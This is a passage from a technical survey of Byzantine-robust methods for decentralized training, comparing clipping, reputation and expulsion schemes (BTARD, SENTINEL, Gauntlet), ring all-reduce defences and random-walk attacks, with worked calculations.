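Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight of neighbour $j$, as in ordinary gossip, and $\tau$ caps the distance between a neighbour's parameters and the node's own. Suppose a node's only parameter is 0, its three neighbours send 1, 3 and 1,000, and all four values have equal weight. With $\tau = 2$, the node treats the neighbours' values as 1, 2 and 2, and moves to 1.25. The attacker that sent 1,000 has no more influence than the honest neighbour that sent 3, whose value is reduced but not discarded.

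He and colleagues object that earlier rules discard this influence. To show this, they built a network of two groups of nodes, with no attackers. Every node was linked to all the others in its own group, but only one link connected the groups. One group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. With the geometric median, trimming or UBAR, the first group reached only about 50% accuracy, because its nodes saw a single model from the other group and discarded it as an outlier. Clipping did about as well as plain averaging.

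A second link between the groups didn't help the older rules. He and colleagues also tried averaging the received models in small random sets before filtering. This helped trimming, but it didn't change UBAR's result and improved the geometric median by only a percentage point. With both changes, all the rules got past 50%.

Giving both groups similar data did not entirely solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, when both groups had the same kinds of images, averaging the models within each group gave a model with over 80% accuracy under trimming and the geometric median. Averaging the models across both groups gave one with less than 30% accuracy, because each group had converged to a different model.

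Unlike the theorems for Basil, the convergence proof for clipping covers non-IID data and losses that are not convex. It also states how much error remains. The average squared gradient falls to a level of order

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}$$

In this expression, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ because of their data. The spectral gap $\gamma$ measures how well the benign subgraph is connected, from 0 if it is disconnected to 1 if all honest nodes are linked to each other. Halving $\gamma$ makes the remaining error four times as large, and the guarantee holds only if $\delta_{\max}$ is small compared with $\gamma^2$.

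The proof has a practical weakness because it sets $\tau$ using information about which neighbours are honest, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) point out in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a different rule that a node can apply without that information, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### How many Byzantine neighbours a graph can bear

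He et al. prove that on some networks no rule works. Their proof uses two groups of nodes, A and B, that are joined by one link and share one Byzantine neighbour. Each honest node holds a number, and the goal is to compute the average. All nodes in A hold 0.

In one case, all nodes in B also hold 0, and the Byzantine node acts as if it belonged to a third group whose nodes all hold 1. The correct average is 0. In the other case, the nodes in B hold 1, and the Byzantine node acts as if it belonged to a group that holds 0. The correct average is then 0.5. In both cases, group A observes one neighbouring group with 0 and another with 1, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only two links, however large the groups are.

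Gaucher and colleagues looked for the exact limit. They measure how well connected the benign subgraph is by its algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and $-1$ for every link. It is 0 if the subgraph is disconnected, and equals the number of honest nodes if they are all linked to each other. Assume that all links have equal weight, and let $\beta$ be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node. If $\mu_2 \le 2\beta$, no rule can guarantee that, on every graph with these values, communication brings the honest nodes closer to their true average.

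Their own rule works whenever $\mu_2 > 4\beta$. It also clips, but each node can compute the clipping distance from what it receives, as the $2\beta$-th largest of its distances to its neighbours. The next table shows the conditions applied to 100 nodes, all linked to each other (author's calculation). The last row uses the condition that Gaucher and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Wu and colleagues, in which $h$ is the number of honest nodes.

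| Condition | Byzantine nodes tolerated |
|---|---|
| $\mu_2 > 2\beta$, the limit for any rule | 33 |
| $\mu_2 > 4\beta$, the rule of Gaucher and colleagues | 19 |
| $\mu_2 \ge 8\beta\sqrt{h}$, the rule of Wu and colleagues | 1 |

Below the limit, unlike data still leave an error. If the nodes communicate several times between gradient steps, the new rule brings the average squared gradient down to the order of

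$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\gamma}, \qquad \theta = \frac{4\beta}{\mu_2}$$

where $\gamma$ is now the ratio of $\mu_2$ to the largest eigenvalue. The first factor is 1 when the attackers have half the tolerable strength ($\theta = 0.5$) and 9 when they have nine tenths of it. The error disappears only if the data are alike, so that $\zeta = 0$, or if there are no attackers.

Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that pushes the two most weakly connected halves of a network apart. In a test on handwritten digits with 26 honest nodes in two groups, it damaged the clipping rule of He and colleagues more than older attacks did. The new rule held up well, although they ran each setting only once.

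In *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026) aim to eliminate the error caused by differences between the nodes' data. Each node also keeps an estimate of the gradient over all the nodes' data. Nodes clip all incoming messages and ignore links at random, choosing those to suspicious neighbours more often.

They show that clipping doesn't distort the honest average if two neighbours give each other the same weight and clip at the same distance. If one node is at 0, the other at 10 and the limit is 2, they move towards each other by equal amounts and their average stays at 5. For strongly convex losses, the remaining error then depends only on mini-batch noise, provided the nodes cut off every Byzantine neighbour completely. Meeting this condition is much of the difficulty, because the nodes must first find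 out which neighbours are Byzantine. If some false messages get through, a further error remains. On handwritten digits, the method beat trimming by up to 4.3 percentage points.

### Which of these limits apply to a ring

The limits of Gaucher and colleagues are severe for gossip on a ring. If one node is Byzantine in a ring of 100, where each node is linked to the ten nearest nodes on each side, $\mu_2$ is at most about 1.5, but a guarantee would require more than 2 (author's calculation). No guarantee based on $\mu_2$ and $\beta$ can therefore cover this graph, though that doesn't prove gossip would fail on it.

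Basil can use the same links and tolerate nine Byzantine nodes in a row, as long as its loss test works. It doesn't need to average the nodes' models, so slow exchange between distant parts of the ring affects it less. The limit of one third doesn't apply, because one honest model in the queue is enough when the nodes hold similar data.

The argument with the invented third group also depends on one Byzantine node being able to pose as a whole group. Basil rules this out by assuming that every node on the ring knows the identities of all the others and can authenticate their messages. He et al. deliberately avoid this assumption because nodes in a sparse network may not be able to reach or identify one another.

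Clipping is hard to transfer to sequential training. When a node's turn comes, its own last model is a full round old, and with 67 honest nodes the newest good model may be 66 steps ahead of it. The clipping distance would have to allow for that much change, which would let an attacker move the model just as far. The cancellation that Dezhboro and colleagues rely on is also absent, because only one node updates its model at a time. The 2026 ring method of Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, averages several models, and they also tested it on non-IID data.

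On any network, including the ring, a training method can't always tell Byzantine nodes from honest nodes that hold different data. Suppose 100 phones train a model that predicts the next word. After "football", the users of 67 phones type "match" and the other 33 type "game". If all the phones are honest, the model should predict "game" with a probability of 0.33. If the 33 are Byzantine and made up their data, the right probability is 0. The messages are the same in both cases, so any method that allows for 33 Byzantine nodes must be wrong by at least 0.165 in one of them (author's example). Sharing data doesn't help, because the 33 phones would share the same sentences either way. Designers can reduce this error only if they know in advance how much honest users may differ.

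## 2021 to 2026: remembering past behaviour and expelling a node

A Basil node ignores a false model but still tests the next model from the same sender. Other methods keep a record of each node's behaviour, and some use it to expel nodes permanently.

### What a record adds

If a filter catches 99% of false models, a Byzantine node that sends one in each of 500 rounds will get about five past it. If the other nodes expel that node the first time they catch it, it has only a 1% chance of getting any false models through (author's calculation).

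A record can also combine weak evidence from many rounds. In the earlier example, a false model was 0.02 worse than the best honest one but still ranked first on 21% of batches of 64 examples. If a sender's models are worse by that amount in each of 25 rounds, the average measured difference has a standard error of 0.005, and the sender looks better than the honest node in about 3 of 100,000 cases (author's calculation).

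Expulsion makes mistakes more harmful, though, because a benign node expelled after a bad turn cannot return. On a ring with $S = b + 1$, a single wrongful expulsion can leave a node receiving only false models. Each wrongful expulsion that the ring must tolerate therefore requires an extra connection, just as a dropout does.

If all nodes expel the same Byzantine node, the ring can close the gap. The bound $b$ then falls by one, and each node needs one fewer stored model. But the nodes first have to agree on which node to expel, and Byzantine nodes can accuse honest ones. A node that measures a high loss on its private pictures cannot prove it without showing the pictures to the others. Touat and colleagues describe the same conflict for robust filters in general, because these filters have to inspect the individual contributions that privacy methods hide.

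### The attacker that waits

Guo and colleagues raise the standing objection to such records, which is that an attacker can behave well at first and send false parameters only in the last few iterations. By then the server's learned profile of the attacker predicts good behaviour, and little training is left to repair the damage. They argue that this attack defeats two schemes for parameter servers. One learned the quality of each worker's updates with a hidden Markov model, which infers a state that nobody can observe directly, and the other applied reinforcement learning to past interactions with the workers.

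The objection is strongest against schemes in which a good record earns a node more influence or fewer checks. If a scheme checks every node equally often and uses the record only to punish, an attacker gains only surprise by waiting. The damage then depends on how many false messages the attacker can deliver before the other nodes expel it, how much harm each message does, and whether training continues long enough afterwards to recover.

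### Checking a peer by repeating its work

Gorbunov and colleagues make every gradient reproducible, so that peers can prove misconduct to each other. Their method, BTARD (Byzantine-tolerant all-reduce), trains on public data that all peers hold. A public random seed determines which examples each peer must use at each step, so anyone can repeat the computation. One step works as follows:

1. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into as many slices as there are peers, and broadcasts a hash of every slice.
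2. It sends the first slice to peer 1, the second to peer 2, and so on. Each peer combines the slices it receives, clips outliers to limit their influence, and returns the result to everyone.
3. With the joint random draw described earlier, the peers pick one or more validators and assign each of them a peer to check.
4. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient and compares it with the hashes. It does this instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.
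5. If the two don't match, the validator accuses the target, and all the other peers repeat the computation. They ban the target if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

The hashes come before the draw, so an attacker must commit to a false gradient before it knows whether anyone will check it.

A peer could also cheat when it combines the slices. If $g_i$ is the slice from peer $i$ and $\tau$ the clipping distance, the correct result $x$ satisfies

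$$\sum_i (g_i - x)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - x \rVert}\right) = 0$$

To check this without sending every peer all the slices, the peers draw a random direction after the combining peer has broadcast a hash of its result. Each peer then publishes one number, the component of its own term in that direction, and the numbers must add up to zero.

Some violations leave no proof. If peer A complains that peer B never sent its slice, the others can't tell who is lying. BTARD therefore lets any peer remove another, but the peer that does so is removed too. An honest peer has reason to do this only to a Byzantine one, so each use removes at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest peer. If 7 of 16 peers are Byzantine, one use leaves at most 6 among 14, and the Byzantine share falls from 43.8% to at most 42.9%.

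### How BTARD fares against waiting attackers

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the objection by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, 7 of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together at every step. The honest peers usually banned all seven within the next 150 steps. Starting the attack at step 10,000 or attacking only from time to time made no significant difference.

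This is expected, because a good record doesn't lower a node's chance of being checked. With one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker is $\frac{1}{16} \times \frac{9}{15}$, or 3.75%, so each attacker can send about 27 false gradients on average before it is banned, no matter when it sends them. If all seven attack at every step, banning them all takes about 37 steps on average (author's calculations, assuming that Byzantine validators never accuse each other).

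Clipping has to limit the damage until then. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except the small coordinated shifts of Baruch and colleagues. Recovering from those required two validators, an eighth of the computing power. The median and other filters failed against most of the attacks, even with a trusted parameter server. Without attackers, strong clipping lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Gorbunov and colleagues also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines, 7 of them malicious. Some attacks raised its loss sharply, but it recovered much faster than training from scratch would have reached the same loss.

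Attacks in the last steps remain a problem. An attacker that starts ten steps before the end has about a 68% chance of escaping a check, and no training follows to undo the damage. The experiments don't measure this, because they report accuracy after the bans. The peers could use their joint random draw to decide when to stop, so that no attacker knows in advance which step is the last (author's suggestion).

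Bans also improve the convergence guarantee. For losses that need not be convex, the number of steps until the gradient norm is down to $\epsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{L\Delta_0}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{L\Delta_0\,\sigma^2}{n\,\epsilon^4} + \frac{n^2\delta\,\sigma^2}{m\,\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the lowest possible loss, $n$ the number of peers, $\delta$ the Byzantine share and $m$ the number of validators. Only the last term comes from the attackers. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies that term by 4 but multiplies the middle term, which comes from ordinary noise, by 16, so at high precision the attackers' term is a small part of the total. Clipping without bans, by contrast, leaves a permanent error when the nodes' data differ.

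BTARD also admits new nodes, but only after they have computed correct gradients for many steps without influencing the model. An attacker can still get in by behaving correctly until it is admitted, but it must do this computation for every false identity, so one machine cannot easily register fifty times.

The method works only with public data. On a ring with public data, a successor could check a model by repeating one gradient step, if it also knew which stored model the sender had started from. Basil can't use this check because its data are mostly private.

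### SENTINEL: comparing signals with a running average

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) protects models too large for one machine. It divides the layers of a language model into successive stages and gives each stage to several workers, which process different mini-batches in parallel. In the forward pass, a worker sends its outputs, called activations, to the next stage. In the backward pass, it sends the previous stage the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received. As on a ring, each worker builds on what it receives, so one false signal corrupts everything computed from it.

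Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and see every signal. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{n_s} \sum_{r=1}^{n_s} h_t^{(r)}$$

In this formula, $n_s$ is the number of workers at the stage and $h_t^{(r)}$ is the signal from worker $r$ at step $t$. The verifier keeps a similar average for the gradients. With $\beta = 0.9$, the value used for activations, a signal loses half its weight in about seven steps.

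The verifier compares each new signal with the average from the step before, using four measures of distance:

- the mean absolute difference between the entries
- the squared difference after rescaling both vectors to the same mean and spread
- the share of entries with opposite signs
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both vectors onto random directions and compares the resulting distributions

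The thresholds adapt to the training. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the valid distances over the last 100 steps. The verifier flags a signal with distance $\Gamma$ if

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

$k$ is usually 1.5, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. For example, with $k = 1.5$ and quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, it flags distances of 1.3 or more and of 0.7 or less. The verifier raises a flag if any one measure is over its threshold.

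The verifier bans a worker immediately if the distance is more than 100 times the threshold. A smaller violation adds one to the worker's counter, and the verifier bans the worker when the counter reaches five. After 100 clean steps in a row, the counter goes down by one. A worker could therefore commit one mild violation in every 101 steps without being expelled. This would gain the worker little, because the verifier leaves flagged signals out of its average and sends the stored average gradient in the backward pass instead.

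Honest workers downstream may produce strange outputs because they received false inputs. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore warns the verifiers of all later stages. Those verifiers stop collecting statistics for that mini-batch and mark any further anomalies as "tainted by upstream" instead of blaming the workers in their stages.

### What SENTINEL catches and what it misses

In the main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those were active at any one time. The F1 score in the table measures how well the bans match the malicious workers, whereas Bristle applies F1 to classes of pictures.

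| Attack | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations 100 steps old | 94.1% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Noise added to activations | 88.0% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Gradients replaced by ones | 94.1% | 3.816 | 10.630 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

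Of the 24 attacks in this series, 16 were detected with an F1 score above 90% and four with a score between 85% and 89%. The other four, which reversed the gradients or flipped some of their signs, were not detected at all. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do little harm, and they prove that undetected workers can shift the end point of training only in proportion to the threshold. But with about one worker in 16 attacking at a time, the loss was 3.990 instead of 3.819. This makes the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, about 19% higher (author's calculation), which is more than negligible harm.

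The running average helps the verifiers avoid banning honest workers. When they compared signals only with the current step's average, 77% of the workers they banned for sending old activations were honest, and the loss rose to 6.248. With the running average, all the banned workers were malicious. An attacker that knew the method tried to pull the average slowly towards a target, but failed. Its signals make up only part of the average, so it needs many accomplices.

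Results were more uneven at larger scale. A model with about 4 billion parameters, trained on 176 workers, ended with a loss of 3.714, compared with 3.668 without attackers. The F1 score was 79.6%, and the verifiers missed nearly a third of the malicious workers. In a test of the smaller model with 256 workers, they found only about a quarter of the workers that added noise. In the test with old activations on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, five out of eight banned workers were honest.

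SENTINEL answers the objection by Guo and colleagues well where its distance measures work. It tests every signal, and a worker's good behaviour only removes its old violations. Most attacks on activations led to a ban after six or seven steps, and several attacks on gradients led to a ban after one.

### The trusted parts of SENTINEL

The verifiers must be honest, and all signals between stages pass through them. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that whoever coordinates the training should run them. They estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. Honest workers must also handle the first and last stages, where they can access the users' data and the loss.

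Training begins with a warm-up among honest workers only. In the experiments, this lasted 1,000 of 5,000 steps. In one example, the owner of a 40-layer model starts with 40 of its own machines and then admits 280 volunteers, so one complete copy of the model stays on trusted machines. Volunteers do most of the computing, but the system still has a central authority.

Each stage also needs an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment provides one with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if the total number of malicious workers is at most

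$$\frac{n_s p}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

where $p$ is the number of stages. For eight workers at each of 16 stages and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this number is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If a quarter of the 128 workers are malicious and take random places, the probability that they make up at least half of some stage is over 80% (author's calculations). The experiments avoid the problem by placing the same number of attackers at every stage.

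A simpler defence gives each task to two workers and compares the results. It caught every attacker, but half of the machines only repeat work. It processed about 6,500 tokens per second, compared with about 13,000 for SENTINEL.

### Gauntlet: a rating for every peer

Gauntlet lets anyone with an internet connection join the training and pays them for useful work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributions to AI with tokens. All peers hold the same model $\theta$, and in each round they upload compressed updates. A validator tests some of these updates on random data $D$:

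$$\mathrm{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

This is Zeno's test without the penalty for large updates. The factor $\beta$ is smaller than the actual learning rate, because full steps gave noisier scores.

A peer's score can vary widely from round to round, but its rank among the others is more stable. The validator therefore ranks a random group of peers each round and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

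A loss test alone would also reward a peer that copies someone else's update. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own data for the round. An honest update should help more on that data than on random data, so the validator keeps a second running score:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{own}}) - \mathrm{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

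A copied update has no special advantage on the copier's data, so $\mu$ stays near zero. Quick checks also test for late, missing or malformed updates and for peers whose model is more than three steps out of sync. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of it. The product of $\mu$ and the rating determines a peer's payment, and the 15 peers with the highest products contribute equally to the next step.

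In this scheme a good record gives a peer influence, so the objection applies fully. The validators compared five peers per round, but 15 updates entered the model, so at least ten entered because of their past ratings, without a loss test in that round. Lidin and colleagues concede that a peer can send one bad update before its rating falls.

They limit the harm by scaling all updates to the same length. If 14 peers agree and the fifteenth sends the exact opposite, the combined update still points in the right direction and keeps 87% of its length (author's calculation). Eight colluding peers out of the 15 could reverse it, but they would first have to do enough useful work to rank among the best, and would then lose their future income. That may deter someone who takes part for the money, but not an attacker willing to pay to ruin the model.

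The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps, though the peers may have processed more data. In simulations, ratings rose for peers with more data and fell for a peer that had fallen three steps behind. The simulations did not include a peer that earned a high rating and then attacked.

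### Covenant-72B and what remains of the server

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join or leave, but each peer was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs. Peers trained alone for 30 steps per round, then uploaded updates compressed more than 146-fold. The system scaled updates relative to their median length so that no single peer would dominate.

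Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B 84.3%. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so these results are better evidence that open training is feasible than that it matches the state of the art. They are also little evidence of robustness, because the run was not a controlled test against a determined attacker.

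Gauntlet distributes part of a parameter server's work. Peers download the selected updates and combine them on their own machines, so no central machine has to compute the new model. Several validators score the peers, and a consensus procedure combines their scores to determine the payments. But a validator still decides whose updates count. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake (the most tokens put up as security) alone supplied the list of the top 15 peers and the saved models for newcomers. All updates also passed through a commercial cloud service, so an outage there would have stopped the training.

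Lidin and colleagues found it hard to do without a common reference model. In an earlier version of their system, the models of peers and validators could drift apart, and validators then could not tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from the drift. Basil nodes avoid this problem because they judge whole models instead of updates to a shared one.

The link between performance and reward may also be weaker than Gauntlet's formulas suggest. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of nearly two years of network-wide data, reports that stake strongly predicts earnings while performance has only a weak effect. The data cover many projects besides Gauntlet, but a system that relies on lost income to deter attackers needs payments that follow performance closely.

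### Identifying Byzantine nodes by statistics

DRSGD-ByMI, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses no trusted validators. Nodes in a gossip network train for a while with an existing filter such as UBAR, then test all their neighbours once, cut the links from suspects and continue without a filter. The aim is exact convergence. A filter that runs throughout training usually leaves a permanent error, because it distorts the average even when it works. If the nodes remove every Byzantine link, they can return to ordinary averaging.

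For the test, each node sets aside some data, splits it into two halves and computes a gradient on each. It sends both gradients to its neighbours. Node $i$ computes a robust average $\hat{g}_i$ of the first gradients it receives and gives neighbour $j$ the score

$$S_{ij} = \left(g_j^{(1)} - \hat{g}_i\right)^{\top} \Omega_i \left(g_j^{(2)} - \hat{g}_i\right)$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ rescales the gradients or selects their most important directions. If the neighbour is honest, its two deviations from the average are independent noise, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. With a single parameter, for example, deviations of 0.3 and −0.2 give a score of −0.06. A Byzantine neighbour's gradients tend to deviate in the same direction both times, so the score is usually positive, as when deviations of 2.0 and 1.9 give 3.8.

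This symmetry also provides the threshold. Node $i$ looks for the smallest $r$ at which

$$\frac{\text{number of scores} \le -r}{\text{number of scores} \ge r} \le \alpha$$

and cuts the links from all neighbours with scores of at least $r$. Strongly negative scores come mostly from honest neighbours, and about as many honest neighbours should have equally strong positive scores. If ten scores are above $r$ and two are below $-r$, about two of the ten suspects are probably honest. The node therefore needs no assumption about the exact distribution of the gradients, and the method works for models with many parameters.

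After the cuts, some links carry models in only one direction, and some nodes would have more influence than others. Each node corrects for this by rescaling its gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient then falls as $1/\sqrt{hK}$, where $h$ is the number of honest nodes and $K$ the number of iterations, which is the same order as without attackers. The proof doesn't require a convex loss, but it assumes that the nodes have found all their Byzantine neighbours and that the honest nodes are still connected.

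In tests with 150 nodes, 30 of them Byzantine, the method reached about 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under three attacks, compared with about 93% for UBAR alone. It beat BALANCE, the distance filter in Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiment, by more than ten percentage points under one attack and by almost nothing under the other two. With $\alpha = 0.2$, between 4% and 40% of the suspects were honest. A node in this network has about 75 neighbours, so it can tolerate losing a few honest ones, unlike a Basil node with $S = b + 1$.

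Missing an attacker does far more harm, because no filter remains after the test. In one setting with 15 Byzantine nodes, 99.9% of the honest nodes found all their Byzantine neighbours, yet the average accuracy over five runs was only 78.8%. With 135 honest nodes, 99.9% means one node missed an attacker in one of the runs. If that run ended at 10%, the accuracy of guessing, and the others near 97%, the average would be about 80% (author's calculation).

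This scheme is more vulnerable than the others to an attacker that waits before misbehaving, because it runs its test only once, after 30 or 100 of 500 iterations in the image experiments. A Byzantine node that behaves honestly until then keeps its links and faces no further check. The theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that Byzantine nodes have false data from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test during training, but it is not known whether this would stop attackers that change their behaviour.

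## 2025 to 2026: poisoned sums, lost models and noisy links

Basil's loss test can reject a false model only if the node receives a complete model to test. Some rings pass on parts of sums instead, and a Byzantine node may send nothing. Noisy radio links also change honest models in transit. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed defences for each of these cases, and one of the studies retested Basil.

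### How a ring adds up gradients

In ring all-reduce, all nodes train the same model in parallel and use the ring only to add up their gradients. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, explain it with three nodes whose gradients have three entries each:

| Node | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −10 |
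| 2 | 8 | −4 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Sum | 22 | 1 | 5 |

Each node starts by sending a different entry to its successor. Node 3 sends its third entry, 8, to node 1. Node 1 adds its own third entry, −10, and sends −2 to node 2, which adds 7 and obtains the full sum, 5. The nodes sum the other two entries in the same way, so after two steps each node holds one finished sum. In two more steps they pass these sums around the ring until every node has all three. Each node then divides the sums by three, and all take the same gradient step.

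With $n$ nodes, each node cuts its gradient into $n$ blocks and sends one block in each of $2(n-1)$ steps. If the gradient has $d$ entries of $m$ bits, a node sends

$$\frac{2md(n-1)}{n}$$

bits per round. This is never more than $2md$, however many nodes take part, whereas the traffic at a parameter server grows in proportion to $n$.

The running sums hide the individual gradients. When node 2 receives −2, it can't determine whether the sum came from −10 and 8 or from −1 and −1. It sees node 1's own value only in the first entry, where node 1 starts the sum. Filters such as Krum and the trimmed mean need each node's values separately, so they can't run on these sums. If node 1 changes its −10 to −200, the third sum falls from 5 to −185, and all three nodes move that parameter in the wrong direction.

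### BRACE: a vote on each parameter

Fang and colleagues' remedy, BRACE, reduces every gradient entry to its sign before the exchange. The nodes add up the signs on the ring as before. The node that holds the finished sum for entry $k$ then turns it into a single vote:

$$a_k = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i[k]) > \lambda \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g_i[k]$ is entry $k$ of node $i$'s gradient and $\lambda$ is a threshold. In the last phase, the nodes pass on only these results, at one bit per entry.

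In the example, the sums of the signs are 3, 1 and 1, so with $\lambda = 2$ the votes are +1, −1 and −1. Changing −10 to −200 now has no effect, because the sign stays the same. The true sums of all three entries are positive, but the rule returns −1 for two of them. A positive threshold favours −1 whenever the nodes disagree. In the main experiments, with 100 nodes and $\lambda = 5$, a result of +1 required at least 53 nodes to report a positive sign, so a tie counted as −1 (author's calculation).

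BRACE reduces the traffic per node to

$$\frac{d(n-1)(m+1)}{n}$$

bits per round, because the second phase needs only one bit per entry. For the classifier with 117,706 parameters and $m = 32$, that is 3.8 megabits instead of 7.5. The formula still allows 32 bits for each sum of signs. With 100 nodes these sums lie between −100 and 100, so eight bits would do, and the traffic could fall to about one megabit (author's calculations).

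A Basil node with $S = 10$ sends about 38 megabits per round, ten times as much as a BRACE node. But a Basil round takes up to 100 training steps in sequence, while a BRACE round takes one. Per step, the whole Basil ring sends about 38 megabits and the whole BRACE ring about 385 (author's calculation).

Fang and colleagues tested BRACE with 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, on non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 24% without attackers and at most 26% under any of eight attacks. Random gradients raised the error of unprotected ring all-reduce to 89%. A backdoor worked on 89% of the marked pictures without protection and on 2% with BRACE.

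Under an attack designed against trimming, BRACE had an error rate of 25% on CIFAR-10, compared with 38% for signSGD, an older method in which the nodes also vote with signs. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to BRACE's threshold, which requires a clearer majority. But with 100 nodes, the threshold raises the number of positive votes needed only from 51 to 53, so such a large effect is surprising.

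BRACE withstood up to 40% malicious nodes on pictures of clothing and failed at 45%. A count of the votes makes this plausible. If all attackers vote −1, the 53 positive votes must all come from honest nodes. With 20 attackers, 53 of the 80 honest nodes must vote positively, or about two thirds. With 40 attackers it is 53 of 60, and with 45 it is 53 of 55, a share that honest nodes with different data will rarely reach (author's calculation).

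### Attackers that relay faithfully

Fang and colleagues let an attacker falsify its own gradient, but their results depend on the attacker then adding and forwarding all messages correctly. They leave it to a separate integrity system to enforce this, whereas Basil doesn't need the assumption.

Without such a system, one node could decide every vote. As each block travels around the ring, every node adds its votes to a running sum. A Byzantine node could replace any of these sums with 1,000 and outvote 99 honest nodes. The nodes could reject impossible values, since a sum of 40 signs must lie between −40 and 40, but the attacker could still erase all the votes cast before its turn by sending −40. In the last phase, it could also flip the finished bits before passing them on, leaving the nodes after it with a different model (author's examples). BTARD's hashes address this kind of cheating,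 but BTARD works only with public data.

The convergence theorem for BRACE gives little support either, so the case for BRACE rests on the experiments. The theorem assumes that the vote on every parameter is more likely to be +1 than −1, even for parameters whose gradient is negative. The proof also treats the update as a vector of length 1, but a vector of $d$ entries, each 1 or −1, has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 343 for the classifier above (author's check).

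### The Pac-Man attack

In training by random walk, each node passes the model to a randomly chosen neighbour. A Byzantine node can do damage without falsifying anything, by never passing on the model it receives. *Random Walk Learning and the Pac-Man Attack* (Chen, Parag and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack.

A Pac-Man node is hard to detect because it confirms that it has received the model and answers all routine checks. It may also end each walk that reaches it only with probability $\zeta$ and forward the rest, so its neighbours still receive models from it now and then. The loss test can't detect the ended walks, since they leave no model to test.

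Starting with several walks only delays the loss of all of them. If each step leads to any of 100 nodes with equal probability and one node ends every walk that reaches it, a single walk lasts 100 steps on average, the last of ten independent walks about 293, and the last of 1,000 about 749 (author's calculations). The nodes must therefore replace lost walks during training, although nobody can see how many are left.

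### Duplicating walks

Egger, Bitar and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Regulating Random Walks for Resilient Decentralized Learning on Graphs*, had already developed a way to estimate this number. In their method, DECAFORK, each node records when it last saw each walk and how long walks usually take to return. When a walk arrives at time $t$, the node computes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2} + \sum_{\ell} S(t - L_\ell)$$

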